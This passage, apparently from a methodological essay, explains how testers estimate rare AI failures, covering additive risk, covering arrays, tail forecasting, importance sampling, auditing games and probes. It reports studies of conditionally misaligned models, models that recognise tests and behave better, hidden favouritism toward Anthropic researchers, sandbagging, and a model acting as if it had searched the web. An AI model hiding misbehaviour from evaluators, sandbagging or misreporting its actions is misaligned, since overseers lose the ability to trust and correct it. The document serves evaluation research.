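### Many small effects that add up

A failure can also depend on many attributes without any interaction in log-odds. Suppose an agent's log-odds of failing are −8 at the baseline, and each of ten attributes adds 1 at its riskier level:

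| Attributes at the riskier level | Log-odds | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | −7 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 |

A tester who changes one attribute at a time and runs each of the 11 cases 100 times has a 39% chance of seeing no failures. Even if the tester knew the exact probabilities, adding the ten shifts in probability would predict a failure rate of 0.006 for the worst case, about 140 times too low.

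The six-test pairwise array for ten attributes does better, but not by enough. If 1 is the riskier level of each attribute, five of its tests have six attributes at that level, and one pass through the array has a 53% chance of showing no failure. If the agent instead fails exactly when its log-odds reach 0, no test in the array can fail, because a failure then requires at least eight attributes at the riskier level. In that case, 56 of the 1,024 combinations fail, and 54 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

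Swapping the labels, so that 0 is the riskier level, turns the first test of the array into the worst case. A tester who can guess which levels are riskier can therefore include the worst case by adding one test.

An additive fit in log-odds can predict the 0.88 without that test, but the number of runs it needs depends heavily on which combinations are tested. The standard error of an estimated log-odds is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, and failures near the baseline are very rare. One-at-a-time tests also measure all ten effects against the same baseline, so an error in the baseline counts nine times in the prediction for the worst case. Predicting the worst case with a standard error of 0.25 in log-odds would take about 11 million one-at-a-time runs, even if the tester divided them optimally among the 11 cases. If the tester instead draws combinations at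 random, with each attribute at its riskier level half the time, about 10% of runs fail, and roughly 2,100 runs give the same precision.

Reading log-odds directly from the model's output doesn't help when an agent's failure takes dozens of steps, because no single number in that output gives the log-odds of the whole failure.

Real effects may also stop being additive well before the outcome reaches its worst possible level. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a shopping test in which up to eight mechanisms, such as sponsored placement and scarcity cues, steer an agent away from the best purchase. A version of GPT-5.6 bought the best product in all 60 runs without these mechanisms and in 31 of 60 with all eight. This drop of 48 percentage points was far smaller than the sum of the eight separate drops and only moderately larger than the drop from sponsored placement alone.

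The overlap is also an interaction in log-odds. Below 50%, the curve that converts log-odds to probability gets steeper, so mechanisms that added up in log-odds would have produced a combined drop at least as large as the sum of their separate drops. An additive prediction would have been too pessimistic about this agent. In contrast, the irrelevant details that Boix-Adsera and Tessler combined mostly added up in log-odds.

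### Three assumptions behind small test sets

The two invented failures help to separate three assumptions that testers can easily confuse:

| Assumption | One failing combination | Ten effects that add up | Test design that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add on a known scale | False | True in log-odds | Fractional factorial or random sample, with an additive fit |
| A few attributes are enough to trigger any failure | False | False | Covering array |
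| Untested cases continue the trend of the tested ones | False | True | Random sample, with a forecast of the highest risks |

None of these implies the others. For instance, the password leak that requires both a long-term goal and an email tool satisfies the second but not the first. A risk that grows with the product of two attributes is not additive in its original units, but it may rise smoothly enough for a tester to extrapolate.

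A high R² supports only one of the three assumptions, additivity, and only for typical cases. When all three are false, as with the single failing combination, a tester has to test nearly every combination, guess well or be lucky to find the failure.

### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing harmless examples into the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the problem instead of removing it, leaving a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions.

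After GPT-4o was trained on data of which 20% was harmful, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22% when the prompt resembled the context of the harmful examples. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were at most 2.1% and 31%. Some models still showed conditional misbehaviour after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

This condition involves just one attribute, so even a one-at-a-time test would reveal it if the tester had thought to include that attribute.

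In the same experiments, misbehaviour increased on average with the share of harmful training data. But on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so testing only the lowest and highest shares would have missed the highest rate of misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small and artificial, but Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found unintended conditional behaviours in widely used models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. For instance, a model may reject a true fact because of the question's format. They attribute these behaviours to accidental patterns in the many separate datasets that developers use for training.

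Whether the situation looks like a test is an especially hard attribute to vary. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tester sees only the better behaviour in every combination of attributes, and even a perfect fit to those results would not show how the model's behaviour differs in real conversations.

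### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Running a prompt once shows only whether the model failed that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of a billionth will both usually pass a single run, but the first is a million times more likely to fail.

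They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Then they fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer prompts. The linear relationship comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.002, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

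Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That share was 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

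In these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of that answer. Forecasts were much more accurate for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When no evaluation prompt gave the bad option a probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude.

The method suits a risk that builds up from many small effects, because a sample without failures still contains near misses. It can't work for the single failing combination if the other 1,023 cases show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment has the same kinds of prompts as the evaluation, only more of them, and they tested increases of at most a thousandfold.

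*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, so these factors overstate the typical error. The evaluation sets also had only 44 prompts. For some other measures, such as reply length, the forecast tended to be too high.

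Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast errors to three causes: random noise, a trend that does not continue in a straight line, and rare kinds of prompt missing from the evaluation set. No forecasting formula can fix the third if common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. They therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model has to guard a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

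Risk probably doesn't change smoothly from one prompt to another, either. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. A tester who measured only the original wording would have had no reason to expect this.

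Angell and colleagues nevertheless made good predictions of the worst risk in a large set of prompts from a smaller set. But they divided the rewritten requests at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts for new kinds of request.

Another option is to sample real use directly, which doesn't require a list of attributes. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict how often each would occur after release. Over three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the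 actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, although their method was usually better where rates changed substantially.

Sampling real use is still subject to the 3/p rule. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

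### Searching for failures

A tester who can measure how close each combination is to failing can search for failures deliberately. In the example with ten small effects, a search that starts at the baseline and repeatedly keeps the change that raises the risk most would reach the worst case in at most 55 further tests. In the example with a single failing combination, every change looks equally harmless until the last one, so the same search is no better than guessing.

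Searching for failures doesn't by itself show how often they will occur in use. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, and can miss others because it tests the wrong kind of input.

*Importance sampling* corrects for the first problem. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001. They estimated probabilities of this size from about 500 answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

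The method requires access to the model's weights and knowledge of what to look for. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that it also needs samples that already contain the failure. If the altered copy never fails in the relevant way, the estimate is zero whatever the true rate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In very small language models, searches over inputs often found no example and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Estimating the probability from the model's activations avoided most of these zeros but introduced other errors, because it relied on assumptions about how activations are distributed. One such method tended to overestimate, which may be acceptable to a tester who worries more about missed disasters than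 about false alarms.

Search can also suggest attributes that a tester has not thought of. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, some of which depend on context. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

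Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it could make such a model write the user's messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. This showed the investigator which attribute triggered the behaviour, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

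These results depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour was trained. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Failing to find a hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has none, especially if nobody knows how the model was trained.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements can, in principle, reveal a condition that the tester's prompts never meet. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. Ordinary chat identified it in one of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features related to regulation and criticism of governments, raised this to eight. But two of the tools that generate varied prompts found it in 15 runs without any internal measurements.

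None of the internal tools helped the investigator find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Even when a tool showed relevant evidence, the investigator sometimes failed to understand it. On models with the more robust training against confessing, internal tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat, partly because misleading signals led the investigator to pursue problems that did not exist.

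Probes have a similar limitation. In Natarajan, Jain and colleagues' *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a single probe for all kinds of deception improved detection only modestly. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved detection more than three times as much, but that requires a tester to know in advance which kind to expect.

It is also easier to find a method that works on known cases than to detect unknown ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team tried to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Several methods that examine model internals looked promising, but only after the team knew which models were underperforming. The exercise involved ten models and one team, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

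A more ambitious approach is to estimate the probability of a failure from the network's weights, without running any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer, which is where testers need the most help. But it requires a precise mathematical description of the inputs, and the main results are for simple networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models.
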